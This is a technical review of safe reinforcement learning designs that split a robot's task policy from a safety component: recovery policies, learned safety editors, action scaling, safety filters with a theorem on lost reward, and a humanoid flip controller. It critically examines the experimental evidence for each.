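The task policy also needs to learn from the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose it proposes to drive forwards, and the recovery policy reverses instead. If the training data record the action as "reverse", the task policy learns nothing about what happens when it proposes to drive forwards, and it may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action with the state and reward that followed. In the task policy's data, driving forwards at that spot moves the robot backwards. The safety critic and the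 recovery policy learn from the executed action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block-lifting task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical research robot, which had to guide the tip of its arm past obstacles using camera images. They measured the ratio of successful episodes to constraint violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot. The robot experiment had only three runs per method and compared Recovery RL with two alternatives, one of which ignored the constraints.

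The simulated comparison is a useful test of the split because four of the five earlier safety methods used the same kind of safety critic as Recovery RL, pretrained on the same data. They used it mainly to train a single policy, whereas Recovery RL used it to decide when a recovery policy should override the task policy. But on the two block-lifting tasks, Recovery RL did best when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and much worse when it had no such model. The single policies did not plan with a model either, so the gain on these tasks may come partly from planning.

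### Learning when to intervene

With a fixed risk threshold, the recovery policy takes control even if it can do no better than the task policy. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a safety agent to decide when to take control. The agent receives a fixed penalty for each intervention, so it has an incentive to intervene only when it expects to lower the penalty from violations by more than that amount. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 10 and the task policy's action has a 30% chance of causing one, for an expected penalty of 3. If the safety agent can reduce the chance to 5%, it lowers the expected penalty by 2.5. It should intervene if the intervention penalty is 1, but not if it is 3. If a collision is certain whatever the robot does, intervening achieves nothing, and the task policy keeps control.

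DESTA separates the aims more sharply than SEditor does. The safety agent's objective includes violations and the intervention charge, but no utility reward. If two actions are equally safe but one sends the robot back to the start, this objective scores them the same. SEditor's hinge loss would distinguish between them. DESTA also has no cost budget, so a designer who wants a particular violation rate has to find a charge that produces it.

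In theory, the safety agent can decide whether to intervene by comparing the estimated value of intervening with the value of leaving the task policy alone. Mguni and colleagues found that training became unstable when they learned these values and the intervention rule together, so they trained a third network to decide whether to intervene, alongside the networks that choose the task action and the safe action.

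The experiments with DESTA used small problems. In the first, an agent chose a route through a one-way network, earning 100 at the goal and losing 5 per step. Each node in the network's unsafe zone had a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 100. DESTA learned the shortest safe route, with a return of 70, faster than six other methods, which tended to go through the unsafe zone. In a simulated lunar landing, it had the highest score and the lowest cost of the methods tested, averaged over five random seeds. These results show that a learned switch can work, but the tasks are much simpler than controlling a walking robot.

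### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, give the safety component less power. Their regulator multiplies each component of the proposed action by a factor between 0 and 1. If the task policy proposes torques of 0.8 and −0.6 and the factors are 0.5 and 1, the robot applies 0.4 and −0.6. The regulator learns to minimise

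b·Q_c(s, ρa) − k·log ρ

where ρ is the factor, Q_c is the predicted future cost of the scaled action, and b and k are weights that the designer chooses. (With several action components, each has its own factor.) The logarithm stops the regulator from making the robot safe by making it motionless, because the second term grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. Halving a component adds about 0.69k to the loss. With the settings that worked best in one of their tests, b = 10 and k = 0.0015, this is worthwhile if it reduces the predicted cost by just over 0.0001. The regulator therefore intervenes at very small risks.

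The method assumes that smaller actions are safer and that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable if the harm comes from excessive speed or torque, but it fails for the robot moving towards a wall. If the task policy proposes to accelerate, the regulator can reduce the acceleration almost to zero, but the robot will still coast into the wall. To brake, it needs an action in the opposite direction, which SEditor's clipped sum can produce but multiplying by a positive factor cannot.

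Dawood and colleagues evaluated the regulator on five Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks, which suit its assumptions. They paired it with two standard learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, and ran each method with three random seeds. The largest difference was on Walker2d, where PPO with PID control accumulated 126 times as much cost during training as the regulator with TD3.

The comparison with SEditor was closer. The SAC version of the regulator had a higher return than SEditor on four of the five tasks and a lower cost on four. The exceptions were Swimmer, where its return was 10% lower, and Walker2d, where its cost was about twice SEditor's. SRCPO, a single-policy method, had a higher return than either version of the regulator on Ant, but at least 23 times the cost. These results contradict the paper's claim that the regulator consistently achieves higher returns and lower costs than earlier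 methods.

Dawood and colleagues also added noise to the robot's observations and actions during training, to imitate imperfect sensors and motors. At the highest noise level, the final return was 41% lower than without noise, and the cumulative cost roughly doubled. They describe the performance as stable, which seems too favorable given these results.

### Are the two subtasks really easier?

All of these designs give the task policy a simpler objective, but they also make its environment less predictable. Suppose the task policy proposes an action of 0.5 near a pillar. Early in training, the safety editor lets the action through and the robot hits the pillar. Later, the editor turns the same proposal into a gentle stop, so what the task policy learned about that action is no longer true. The editor has a similar problem because, as the task policy improves, it proposes different actions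 and takes the robot to different places. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task policy's environment changes as the recovery policy and critic learn, even within an episode. The usual theory of reinforcement learning applies to their task policy only if they assume that the recovery policy and critic stop changing after pretraining.

For the same reason, Yu and colleagues say that a designer who starts with a pretrained task policy cannot freeze it. Even if the policy was the best one without an editor, it needs further training because the editor changes the effects of its proposals. Zhang and colleagues likewise train their task policy through the safety filter so that it can adapt to interventions.

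DESTA is a partial counterexample. Mguni and colleagues used a standard shortest-path algorithm as the task policy in their route problem, and the safety agent learned to adapt to it. They also made a policy safe after pretraining it on reward alone. Their main convergence theorem applies here because it assumes a given task policy and that only the safety agent learns. But the shortest-path algorithm can calculate a new route from wherever the safety agent sends it, while a frozen neural network may have no useful response to an intervention that was absent from its training.

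A robot can also get stuck switching between the two policies. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot with an obstacle between it and the goal. The task policy drives the robot forwards until the risk exceeds the threshold, and the recovery policy drives it back. As soon as the risk falls, the task policy drives it forwards again. The researchers found that this could continue even after training had converged, because each policy was doing its own job and neither job included steering the robot around the obstacle.

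They remedy this by giving the task policy an extra reward when, in risky states, it proposes an action similar to the recovery policy's. To see what the task policy had learned, they switched off the recovery policy after training. Without the extra reward, the task policy had an average cost of 8.0 and a reward of 23.7. With one version of the extra reward, the cost fell to 4.3 and the reward to 22.2. The task policy had learned something about safety, which partly reverses the separation. With the recovery policy switched on during training, the average ratio of reward to cost improved only from 2.56 to 2.68. These results all come from a single navigation environment.

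Even with a short planning horizon, the safety subtask can be hard, whether in detecting danger or in escaping it. At least 95% of Recovery RL's violations on the original block-lifting task, and at least 83% in the maze, happened while the recovery policy was already in control. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to escape it, perhaps because it took over too late. On the surgical robot, by contrast, every violation happened before the recovery policy took over.

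Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a task policy that ignores safety keeps pushing against the safety boundary and causes jittery interventions. They instead train a single policy on a value estimate that combines task reward with safety. Their analysis helps explain why learning the two together is difficult. Each full update brings the safety estimate closer to its correct value if the policy stays fixed, and does the same for the combined estimate if the safety estimate stays fixed. But when both estimates change, a tiny change in the combined estimate can make a different action look best, and that action may be much less safe. The correct safety value can then change suddenly, so steady progress is no longer guaranteed.

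Rao and colleagues deal with this by learning the safety estimate much faster than the combined one, so that it has nearly settled before the policy changes much. They prove that this converges for problems with finitely many states and actions. SEditor's safety critic has a similar difficulty because it must evaluate two changing policies at once, but SEditor uses the same learning rate for its policies and critics. Recovery RL pretrains the safety component before task training begins. If the safety component then stays fixed throughout task training, the task policy has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in an environment whose rules don't change.

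## The claim that separation need cost nothing

Many researchers have assumed that even with a fixed safety component, a fully trained task policy earns less than the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system oscillate. They argue that this loss of reward is avoidable. Their theorem shows that, with a perfect filter, a task policy trained on utility reward alone can match the best policy that never fails.

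### Projection onto a safe set

There were good reasons to expect separation to reduce the return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle and would crash at any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5. A task policy that ignores safety proposes 0.1. The filter changes this to 0.5, which takes the robot round the right of the obstacle for a return of 5. Steering at −0.5 would take it round the left for a return of 8, so the nearest safe action is not the best one.

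Gros and colleagues attribute the loss in performance to training that ignores the filter, and do not conclude that filters must reduce performance. They don't say how large the loss is, because that depends on the problem. One of their proposed remedies is for Q-learning, in which the agent learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. They recommend picking the highest-valued safe action, instead of picking the highest-valued action overall and then moving to the nearest safe one. In the example, this gives −0.5 directly.

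They derive gradient corrections for methods that train a policy network. If the policy always outputs the same action in a given state, the correction removes the part of each update that would move the action past the safety limit, because the filter would cancel it anyway. If the policy samples its actions, the update should credit the proposed action with the result of the executed one, much as Recovery RL does when it relabels its data.

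Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues later proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Both arrangements use the same filter, so this result does not show how much the filter itself reduces return. Oh and colleagues addressed that question a month later.

### The theorem

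Oh and colleagues give the name safety-critical MDP to the problem of maximising expected discounted reward under a prohibition. A perfect safety filter, written φ, takes a state s in the maximal safe set and a proposed action a, and returns the action to execute. It meets two conditions:

1. φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal.
2. If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

As before, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in the maximal safe set. The conditions allow the filter to replace an unsafe action with any safe one, such as the nearest safe action or braking as hard as possible, as long as its rule stays the same.

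The filtered environment is the original environment with the filter built in. When the task policy proposes a, it receives the reward for φ(s, a) and moves to a state that follows from φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues prove three claims about training in this environment:

1. The agent never leaves the maximal safe set, whatever learning algorithm the designer uses and however bad the task policy is at first.
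2. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with discounting, bounded rewards and fixed rules also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a task policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy run with the same filter comes within ε of the best return that any never-failing policy can achieve in the original environment.

### Why the best returns coincide

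The proof of the last claim compares policies that run through the filter with policies that choose only safe actions without a filter.

Any policy becomes safe when its actions pass through the filter, because each filtered action keeps the agent in the maximal safe set, where the filter can again find a safe action. The best return in the filtered environment therefore can't exceed the best return of a safe policy. It can't be lower either, because the filter doesn't change a policy that chooses only safe actions, so that policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The two best returns are therefore equal.

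This argument requires that any policy that might leave the maximal safe set has some chance of failure, and Oh and colleagues show that it does. If such a policy were certain never to fail, adding the states it visits to the set would produce a larger safe set, which is impossible because the original set was already the largest.

The formal version compares one step of the Bellman backup in each problem, where V is the estimated value of the next state:

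max over all a: r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] = max over safe a: r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

On the left, s′ is the state reached by taking the filtered action. The two sides are equal because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. Since γ is less than 1, repeated backups converge to a single solution, which is the same for both problems.

For example, suppose a robot can accelerate, coast or brake, for returns of 10, 7 and 4. Accelerating is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with braking. The three proposals then return 4, 7 and 4, and the best proposal is to coast, which is also the best safe action. Training in the filtered environment can also remove the loss in the steering example. There, proposing 0.1 returns 5 and proposing −0.5 returns 8, so the policy can learn to propose −0.5.

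A policy trained without the filter doesn't get this benefit. It learns to accelerate, and when a designer adds the filter afterwards, the robot brakes and earns 4 instead of 7. Oh and colleagues call their task policy "agnostic" to the filter, meaning only that it needs no model of the filter and no penalty for interventions, but the policy still has to learn from filtered experience.

The filter must also stay in place after training. If it replaced accelerating with coasting, both proposals would be worth 7, and training could settle on either. Without the filter, a policy that had settled on accelerating would be unsafe.

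The perfect filter does not depend on the utility reward, so a designer can build it once and use it to train policies for many tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

The argument needs more care in a competitive game, where each player's safety and reward also depend on the opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a safe action as one that keeps the player in its safe set whatever the opponent does. They show that if neither player can gain by changing policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so a switch that helped in the original game would also help in the filtered one. However, this guarantee covers only opponents that also keep to safe actions, and one that takes unsafe actions might still find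 a weakness.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the approach with the Car robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside a square wall. The obstacles stay in the same places, whereas the standard navigation tasks use random layouts.

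They used two filters, both of which rely on a safety policy trained beforehand. The value-based filter hands control to the safety policy when a learned estimate of safety falls below a threshold. At every step, the rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allows the action only if the simulated robot safely slows almost to a stop. Since a stationary Car remains safe, this check is reliable when the simulator is accurate.

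Oh and colleagues trained the task policies with SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and compared them with CPO and with SAC without a filter. In the unfiltered SAC runs, each episode ended at the first violation, so the agent lost any later reward. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during task training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
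|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | About the same as SAC without a filter | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either method without a filter | About the same as SAC without a filter | About the same as SAC without a filter |
| SAC with termination | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | About the same as with either filter | Below the rollout-based filter |
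| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, but caught up with SAC without a filter after longer training |

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly. Nobody knows the best safe return on either task, so matching other methods does not show that a policy reached it. On Circle, the value-based filter must have fallen short of the best safe return, because the rollout-based filter got a higher return without any violations. The rollout-based filter may also reject some safe actions, since it allows a proposal only when this particular safety policy can stop the robot within 100 steps. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training, not the safety policy's earlier training.

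The comparison with CPO is less informative than the comparison with SAC. Oh and colleagues write that all methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists hidden layers of 64 units for CPO and 256 for the SAC policies. CPO also updates its policy from newly collected experience, whereas SAC reuses old data, so CPO was likely to be behind after a short training run. Compared with SAC alone, the filters reduced violations on Goal without reducing the final return, and the rollout-based filter increased the final return on Circle.

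Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to motivate FAITH, though they note that it does not cover their learned filter. They also provide a closer test, a task with a robot between two limits, where the braking formula gives the exact safe set and the optimal controller. That controller had an average return of −219.37, and a PPO policy trained through an exact filter had −219.40. The theorem's prediction therefore held almost exactly, though on a problem with only two state variables and a known solution.

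### The price of an over-strict filter

The theorem assumes that the filter uses the maximal safe set. In practice, designers often use a smaller set because it is easier to calculate or leaves a safety margin.

In the braking example, the robot can stop before the wall exactly when p + v²/2 ≤ 1. Suppose a cautious designer instead requires

p + v² ≤ 1

This rule is safe, but it forbids many states from which the robot could still stop. For example, the state (0.5, 0.8) gives a sum of 1.14, so the rule excludes it, although the robot could brake in time. At position 0.5, the rule limits the robot's speed to about 0.71, even though speeds up to 1 are safe.

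The stricter filter makes the robot take longer to reach the wall and stop there. Suppose the robot starts at rest at position 0 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of 1. With the exact filter, it accelerates for the first half of the distance and brakes for the second half, which takes 2 seconds. With the stricter filter, it has to start braking a third of the way along, at half strength, and the trip takes 2.45 seconds, or 22% longer. More training can't reduce this time, because the filter blocks every faster policy.

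The proof still works if the smaller set replaces the maximal one, provided the robot can always stay inside the smaller set and the filter allows every action that keeps the robot there. The task policy can then reach the best return within the smaller set. The return lost to the filter is the difference between that return and the best return within the maximal set. This loss may be zero if the task never takes the robot near the boundary, and large if the reward is highest there.

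Zhang and colleagues measured such a loss by training PPO through a simplified filter that ignored the robot's acceleration limit. This kind of filter usually limits speed to a fixed multiple of the distance to the wall. With a multiple of 0.5, the average return was −241.39, about 10% worse than the optimum. With a multiple of 3, every episode included a violation because the filter was too loose. At a distance of 0.5, for example, it would allow a speed of 1.5, but the robot can stop only from speeds up to 1. The true speed limit is the square root of twice the distance, so no fixed multiple matches it everywhere.

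Whether a rule is too strict also depends on what can go wrong. If the brakes sometimes work at only half strength, the robot may need a distance of v² to stop, and the "cautious" rule describes the maximal safe set exactly. An action is safe only if every possible next state is safe, however unlikely. If a rare gust of wind could push the robot into the wall from anywhere, no state would be safe, and the theorem would not apply. Oh and colleagues therefore intend their approach for systems with bounded disturbances, which engineers can plan for.

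### Safe starts and fixed rules

The theorem assumes that every training episode begins in the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues met this condition by starting the Car well away from obstacles. Some starts in Zhang and colleagues' task did not meet it, and the theorem does not cover what a filter should do from there. The same problem occurs if an unexpected push moves the robot out of the set during an episode.

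The convergence claim also requires the filter and the environment to follow fixed rules, so it does not cover SEditor, or Recovery RL when its critic and recovery policy keep learning. A designer can freeze the filter before task training begins, but any mistakes in it will then remain.

### Why the result does not extend to budgets

Under a prohibition, the filter can judge actions one at a time, because a policy avoids failure if and only if all its actions are safe. But under a budget, whether a particular cost is acceptable depends on how often the policy incurs it and what else the policy does.

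In the two-route example, the risky route earns 10 at a cost of 1, the safe route earns 4 at no cost, and the best policy under a budget of 0.5 takes each route half the time. A filter that uses only the state and the proposed action must either always allow the risky route or always block it, so it cannot produce this policy when the task policy is trained on reward alone. If the filter allows the risky route, the task policy will always take it, for an average cost of 1, which is twice the budget. If the filter blocks it, the average reward is 4 and the budget goes unused.

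The designer could make the filter block each risky proposal with probability one half, or have it keep a record of past trips and allow every second risky proposal. But the proof would no longer apply, because the filter would treat the same action in the same state differently on different trips. The designer would also have to know what proportion to block, and with several risky routes, the right proportion depends on how much reward each one offers.

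A learned editor with a multiplier λ can aim at a budget because its utility critic estimates how much utility an edit would lose. In SEditor's objective, changing the risky route to the safe one loses 6 units of utility and saves 1 unit of cost. The editor therefore switches routes as λ passes 6, as a single policy does, and it has to choose between the routes at random to keep the half-and-half mixture after training. Because the editor's objective includes the utility reward, the designer also can't simply reuse the editor for another task.

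The claim that separation loses no reward holds only in comparison with the best policy that never fails. Even a perfect filter can earn less reward than a policy with a failure budget, because the filter allows no failures.

### Optimal policies and learning speed

The theorem concerns the return a task policy approaches as training continues, but real training stops earlier. Two training methods with the same optimum can still produce very different policies after a million steps. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, as they are for most robots. They consider the equality of the optimal values an important theoretical result that offers limited practical guidance.

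The convergence claim is also conditional, because it only extends an existing guarantee to the filtered environment. The guarantees that Oh and colleagues cite cover simple Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every pair of state and action, and certain forms of actor-critic learning. The neural networks in their experiments only approximate these methods.

The guarantees also require the learner to try enough different actions, and a filter can make this harder. If only 1% of the possible actions are safe in some state, a proposal chosen uniformly at random passes unchanged about once in a hundred attempts. The filter replaces the other 99, so the learner discovers little about how the safe actions differ. This does not matter with unlimited training, but it can slow progress considerably.

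A filter can also speed up learning by preventing unproductive exploration. On Circle, SAC learned much faster with the rollout-based filter than without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes an unfiltered robot into the wall, whereas a filtered robot spends its training on useful driving. The benefit was smaller on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. Oh and colleagues leave the general effect of filters on learning speed to future research.

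The comparison of learning speed also leaves out the training needed to build the filter. The safety policy trained for 2 million steps, which is 20 times the task training on Goal and 13 times that on Circle. Even if ten tasks shared the filter, it would add 200,000 steps to each. This extra training may be worthwhile if simulation takes few resources and violations on the real robot have serious consequences.

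Under a prohibition, as under a budget, a decomposed design can't beat the best single policy. If it earns more reward than a single policy in an experiment, the advantage must come from faster or more reliable learning, or from another difference between the methods, such as the size of their networks.

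## Does the gain come from the split or from a larger network?

SEditor trains two policy networks rather than one, so its additional parameters alone could explain any extra reward it earns at the same level of harm. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing SEditor with a single policy whose network was twice the usual size. SEditor still did much better, and they conclude that its design matters more than the range of behaviour its networks can represent.

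### SEditor against a doubled network

The experiment covered 14 tasks. Twelve were Safety Gym navigation tasks, in which the Point and Car robots each did Goal, Button and Push at two levels of clutter. Yu and colleagues gave the robots a more detailed distance sensor because they found that a robot needs to perceive the shapes of obstacles to meet a very strict limit. The other two were car-racing tasks with a camera view from above. Leaving the track was a violation in one of them, and only hitting an obstacle was a violation in the other. Layouts and tracks changed with every episode, and the target on all 14 tasks was at most one violation per 2,000 steps. They ran each method with three random seeds on the navigation tasks and nine on the racing tasks.

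The main competitor was a single policy trained with SAC and a Lagrange multiplier. Its policy network was doubled in size, its critics were as large as SEditor's, and it used the same learning rates and batch sizes. To compare the methods, Yu and colleagues calculated a safety-weighted utility score:

score = min(1, target violation rate / actual violation rate) × (utility / utility of SAC without constraints)

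Utility is the success rate on the navigation tasks and the return on the racing tasks. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes on a task where unconstrained SAC succeeds in 90%. If the policy meets the violation target, its score is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and committing even fewer violations doesn't raise it. If the policy commits twice as many violations as the target allows, its score is halved to 0.44.

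SEditor averaged 1.10 over all 14 tasks, and the doubled single policy averaged 0.67. SEditor scored much higher than every competitor on seven of the navigation tasks and about the same as the best competitor on the other five. Those five include CarGoal2 and PointGoal1, where it tied with the doubled policy. The gap was large on both racing tasks, where only SEditor met the violation target by the end of training.

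SEditor might simply have learned faster. Yu and colleagues therefore trained both methods for 10 million steps on the navigation tasks, by which point neither was still improving. The average scores were 1.04 for SEditor and 0.89 for the doubled policy:

| Task and level | Car, doubled policy | Car, SEditor | Point, doubled policy | Point, SEditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
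| Goal 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Button 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Button 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push 1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Push 2 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 1.42 |

About two-thirds of the remaining gap comes from the two Push 2 tasks. Without them, the averages would be 0.98 and 0.92. The doubled policy was ahead on two tasks and level on three. So with enough training, a single policy comes close to SEditor on most of these navigation tasks. Yu and colleagues did not report a longer run for the racing tasks.

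The robots' paths suggest why SEditor learned faster. At four stages of training, Yu and colleagues recorded 100 attempts by each method on the same PointGoal2 map. The doubled policy respected the constraints after a tenth of its training, but it stayed in a small region and took some time to find the goal. SEditor soon explored the gaps between obstacles. The result comes from only one map, but it fits the argument that correcting an action interferes less with exploration than penalising it. *Safety Correction from Baseline* (2022), which also trains a baseline agent and a separate safe agent, similarly argues that a single policy explores too little when its updates are cautious.

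Yu and colleagues also ran SEditor on the original PointGoal1 task with the usual, looser cost limit. After 25 million steps its return was about 29, compared with 26 for a single policy with PID control of the multiplier. The PID figure came from an earlier paper, which used different settings. Still, the relative difference is much smaller than that between the overall scores of 1.10 and 0.67.

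### Same networks, different results

Two variants of SEditor also test whether the gain comes from capacity, because they have the same two policy networks but use them differently. If only the extra parameters mattered, the variants should do as well as the original.

In the first variant, the editor outputs the whole action instead of a correction. It still sees the task policy's proposal, and the hinge loss still penalises it for choosing an action with lower utility. On the navigation tasks, this variant earned clearly less utility than SEditor. Both have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from how the editor uses the proposal.

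Adding a correction to the proposed action makes the editor's task easier because many outputs lead to equally good actions. If the proposal is 0.9 and the best action is 1, any correction from 0.05 to 1 works, because SEditor doubles the correction and clips the sum to 1. An editor that outputs the whole action has to output 1. Yu and colleagues plotted the editor's objective at several moments in an episode and found that the additive version had a much larger set of best outputs, which nearly always included values close to zero.

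On the racing tasks, however, the overwriting variant did about as well as SEditor, so the additive correction cannot explain SEditor's large lead over the doubled policy on those tasks. The overwriting editor is close to a single policy trained on reward and cost, but it differs in two ways, either of which might explain the lead. It receives a proposal that already suits the task, and utility stops affecting it once its action is at least as good as the proposal.

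The second variant keeps the additive correction but replaces the hinge loss with the squared L2 distance between the proposed and executed actions. It matched SEditor on the navigation tasks but earned much less reward on the racing tasks, and it barely improved during training on the track with obstacles. A two-policy design can therefore fail if the editor has the wrong objective, even with as many parameters as SEditor.

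### What the doubled baseline leaves open

Yu and colleagues tried only one larger network, double the size of the original. Their standard navigation policy has three hidden layers of 256 units, and they do not say whether they made the larger one wider or deeper. Doubling the width quadruples the number of connections between hidden layers, while adding layers increases that number more slowly. Testing one larger size also cannot show whether performance had stopped improving with size. If the single policy's score kept rising with size, a network four or eight times as large might match SEditor.

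The final paper also leaves out a normal-size version of the same baseline, although an earlier preprint listed one among its comparison methods. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results how doubling the network affected the single policy. A larger network can be harder to train, so the doubled version may not have performed better than the normal-size one.

The scoring method can exaggerate the gap between the two methods. Both methods' scores on a task are divided by unconstrained SAC's performance, which cannot change which one wins but does affect how much the task contributes to the average. Suppose two policies meet the violation target and succeed in 60% and 40% of episodes. If unconstrained SAC succeeds in 80%, their scores are 0.75 and 0.50. If it succeeds in only 40%, they are 1.50 and 1.00, and the gap is twice as wide. Unconstrained SAC was weaker than SEditor with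 the Point robot and on the racing task where leaving the track is a violation. Without a penalty to keep it on the track, SAC's car easily got lost and wasted much of the episode.

The methods also differ in which action distributions they can represent, and this has little to do with the number of parameters. In each state, the doubled policy draws every component of its action from a distribution with a single peak. When it faces a pillar, it can favour steering left or steering right, but it cannot favour both while avoiding the middle. A wider or deeper network would not remove this restriction. SEditor can favour both, because its editor receives the proposed action as input and can turn a slight left into a sharp left and a slight right into a sharp right.

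SEditor also adds randomness twice, once in the proposal and once in the edit, so some of the better exploration may come from extra noise. On the navigation tasks, each network's output varies over roughly a tenth of the permitted range, and SEditor doubles the editor's output before adding it to the proposal. Unless the editor cancels some of the proposal's randomness, the executed action can vary up to three times as widely as the single policy's. On the racing tasks, Yu and colleagues doubled the target spread for one of SEditor's networks but not for the single policy. Extra noise is probably not the whole explanation on those tasks, because the overwriting variant did about as well there without the added and doubled noise.

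### A humanoid robot that must choose how to fail

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared separate policies with several kinds of single network on a harder problem, in which a humanoid robot attempts a flip lasting one or two seconds. If the flip goes wrong, the robot may still be able to land on its feet, or it may only be able to fall in a way that protects its head and hands.

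Their system, VAPS (viability-aware policy selection), has a separate policy for each outcome:

- The nominal policy follows a recorded human flip. Its training episodes end as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording, so it never learns what to do after that.
- The abort policy ignores the flip and tries to land upright with both feet on the ground.
- The protective-fall policy tries to limit the force on the head, hands and joints.

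Two further networks, one for the nominal policy and one for the abort policy, each estimate the probability that no part of the robot except the feet will touch the ground in the next 50 steps (one second) if that policy keeps control. VAPS continues with the flip while the nominal policy's probability is above 0.2. At 0.2 or below, it switches to the abort policy if that policy's probability is above 0.87, and otherwise to the protective fall. For example, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.9, the robot aborts. If the second probability then drops to 0.8, it switches to the protective fall. It never switches back during the same flip.

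Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is complex and tried to replace it with one network. In the first attempt, they trained an end-to-end policy on the flip reward minus a weighted penalty for damage to the head, hands and joints. Trained from scratch, the policy either did not flip or learned a shortcut that avoided turning upside down. They therefore started from the trained nominal policy and tried eight damage weights from 0 to 30, with five seeds each.

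In the second attempt, Ju and colleagues trained single networks, called students, to imitate an idealised version of VAPS. Whenever the alarm sounded, this teacher simulated what would happen under each policy and chose one that succeeded. Protective falls made up only 12.7% of the examples after a switch, so they trained further students with that share raised to half. They also used DAgger, a method in which the student acts and the teacher provides the correct actions for the situations the student reaches. They gave some students a memory, either by feeding them the last five observations or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

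The table shows results for a simulated Unitree G1 robot attempting a front flip under random disturbances. The end-to-end row uses the best damage weight, 10.

| Method | Completed flips | Head contact | Hand contact | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| VAPS | 59.6% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 26.1% |
| VAPS with only the abort policy as backup | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
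| VAPS with only the protective fall as backup | 59.6% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 40.4% |
| End-to-end policy | 61.9% | 24.0% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Student | 57.4% | 23.1% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| Student, more protective falls | 58.0% | 17.9% | 36.7% | 38.4% |
| Student, more protective falls and DAgger | 56.3% | 10.1% | 39.7% | 42.3% |
| Student, last five observations | 55.5% | 25.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| Recurrent student | 58.7% | 24.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% |
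| Recurrent student, more protective falls | 56.0% | 15.4% | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| Recurrent student, more protective falls and DAgger | 56.1% | 17.9% | 33.6% | 34.8% |

VAPS reduced head contact from 27.7% to 1.6%, while the flip completion rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With a lower alarm threshold, it completed about as many flips as the nominal policy alone, with head contact of about 4.6%. None of the single networks performed nearly as well. The best student had head contact in 10.1% of episodes and completed fewer flips than VAPS. The end-to-end policy lowered head contact by about four percentage points at most, and larger damage weights made its training unstable.

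The robot fell less often, however, with only the abort policy as backup: in 7.4% of episodes, compared with 26.1% for the full VAPS system. The full system often chooses a protective fall when the robot could have landed on its feet, because a failed abort is more likely to end with a blow to the head. A designer who cared more about preventing falls than about protecting the head would prefer the abort-only version.

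Ju and colleagues also tested the full system on a physical robot, the LimX Oli, using a side flip as the task. The selected policy met its own objective in 15 of 18 trials. They report no physical tests of the single networks.

### Failing to represent and failing to learn

A single network might do worse than VAPS because it cannot represent all three behaviours and the rule for switching between them, or because it can represent them but training did not find the right weights. Only the first problem would require a larger network.

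The students provide some evidence for the second explanation. Changing the training data reduced the single-observation student's head contact from 23.1% to 10.1%. Ju and colleagues report no change to the network, so 23.1% was probably not the limit of what it could represent. They conclude that the students learned how to protect the head but not when to start. Consistent with this, the student with the lowest head contact fell in 42.3% of episodes, more often than the nominal policy alone.

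But the same results could come from a network that is too small. As head contact decreased, hand contact and falls increased, which might happen if the network lacked the capacity to improve at one skill without getting worse at another. Ju and colleagues do not report the size of any student or test a larger one, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

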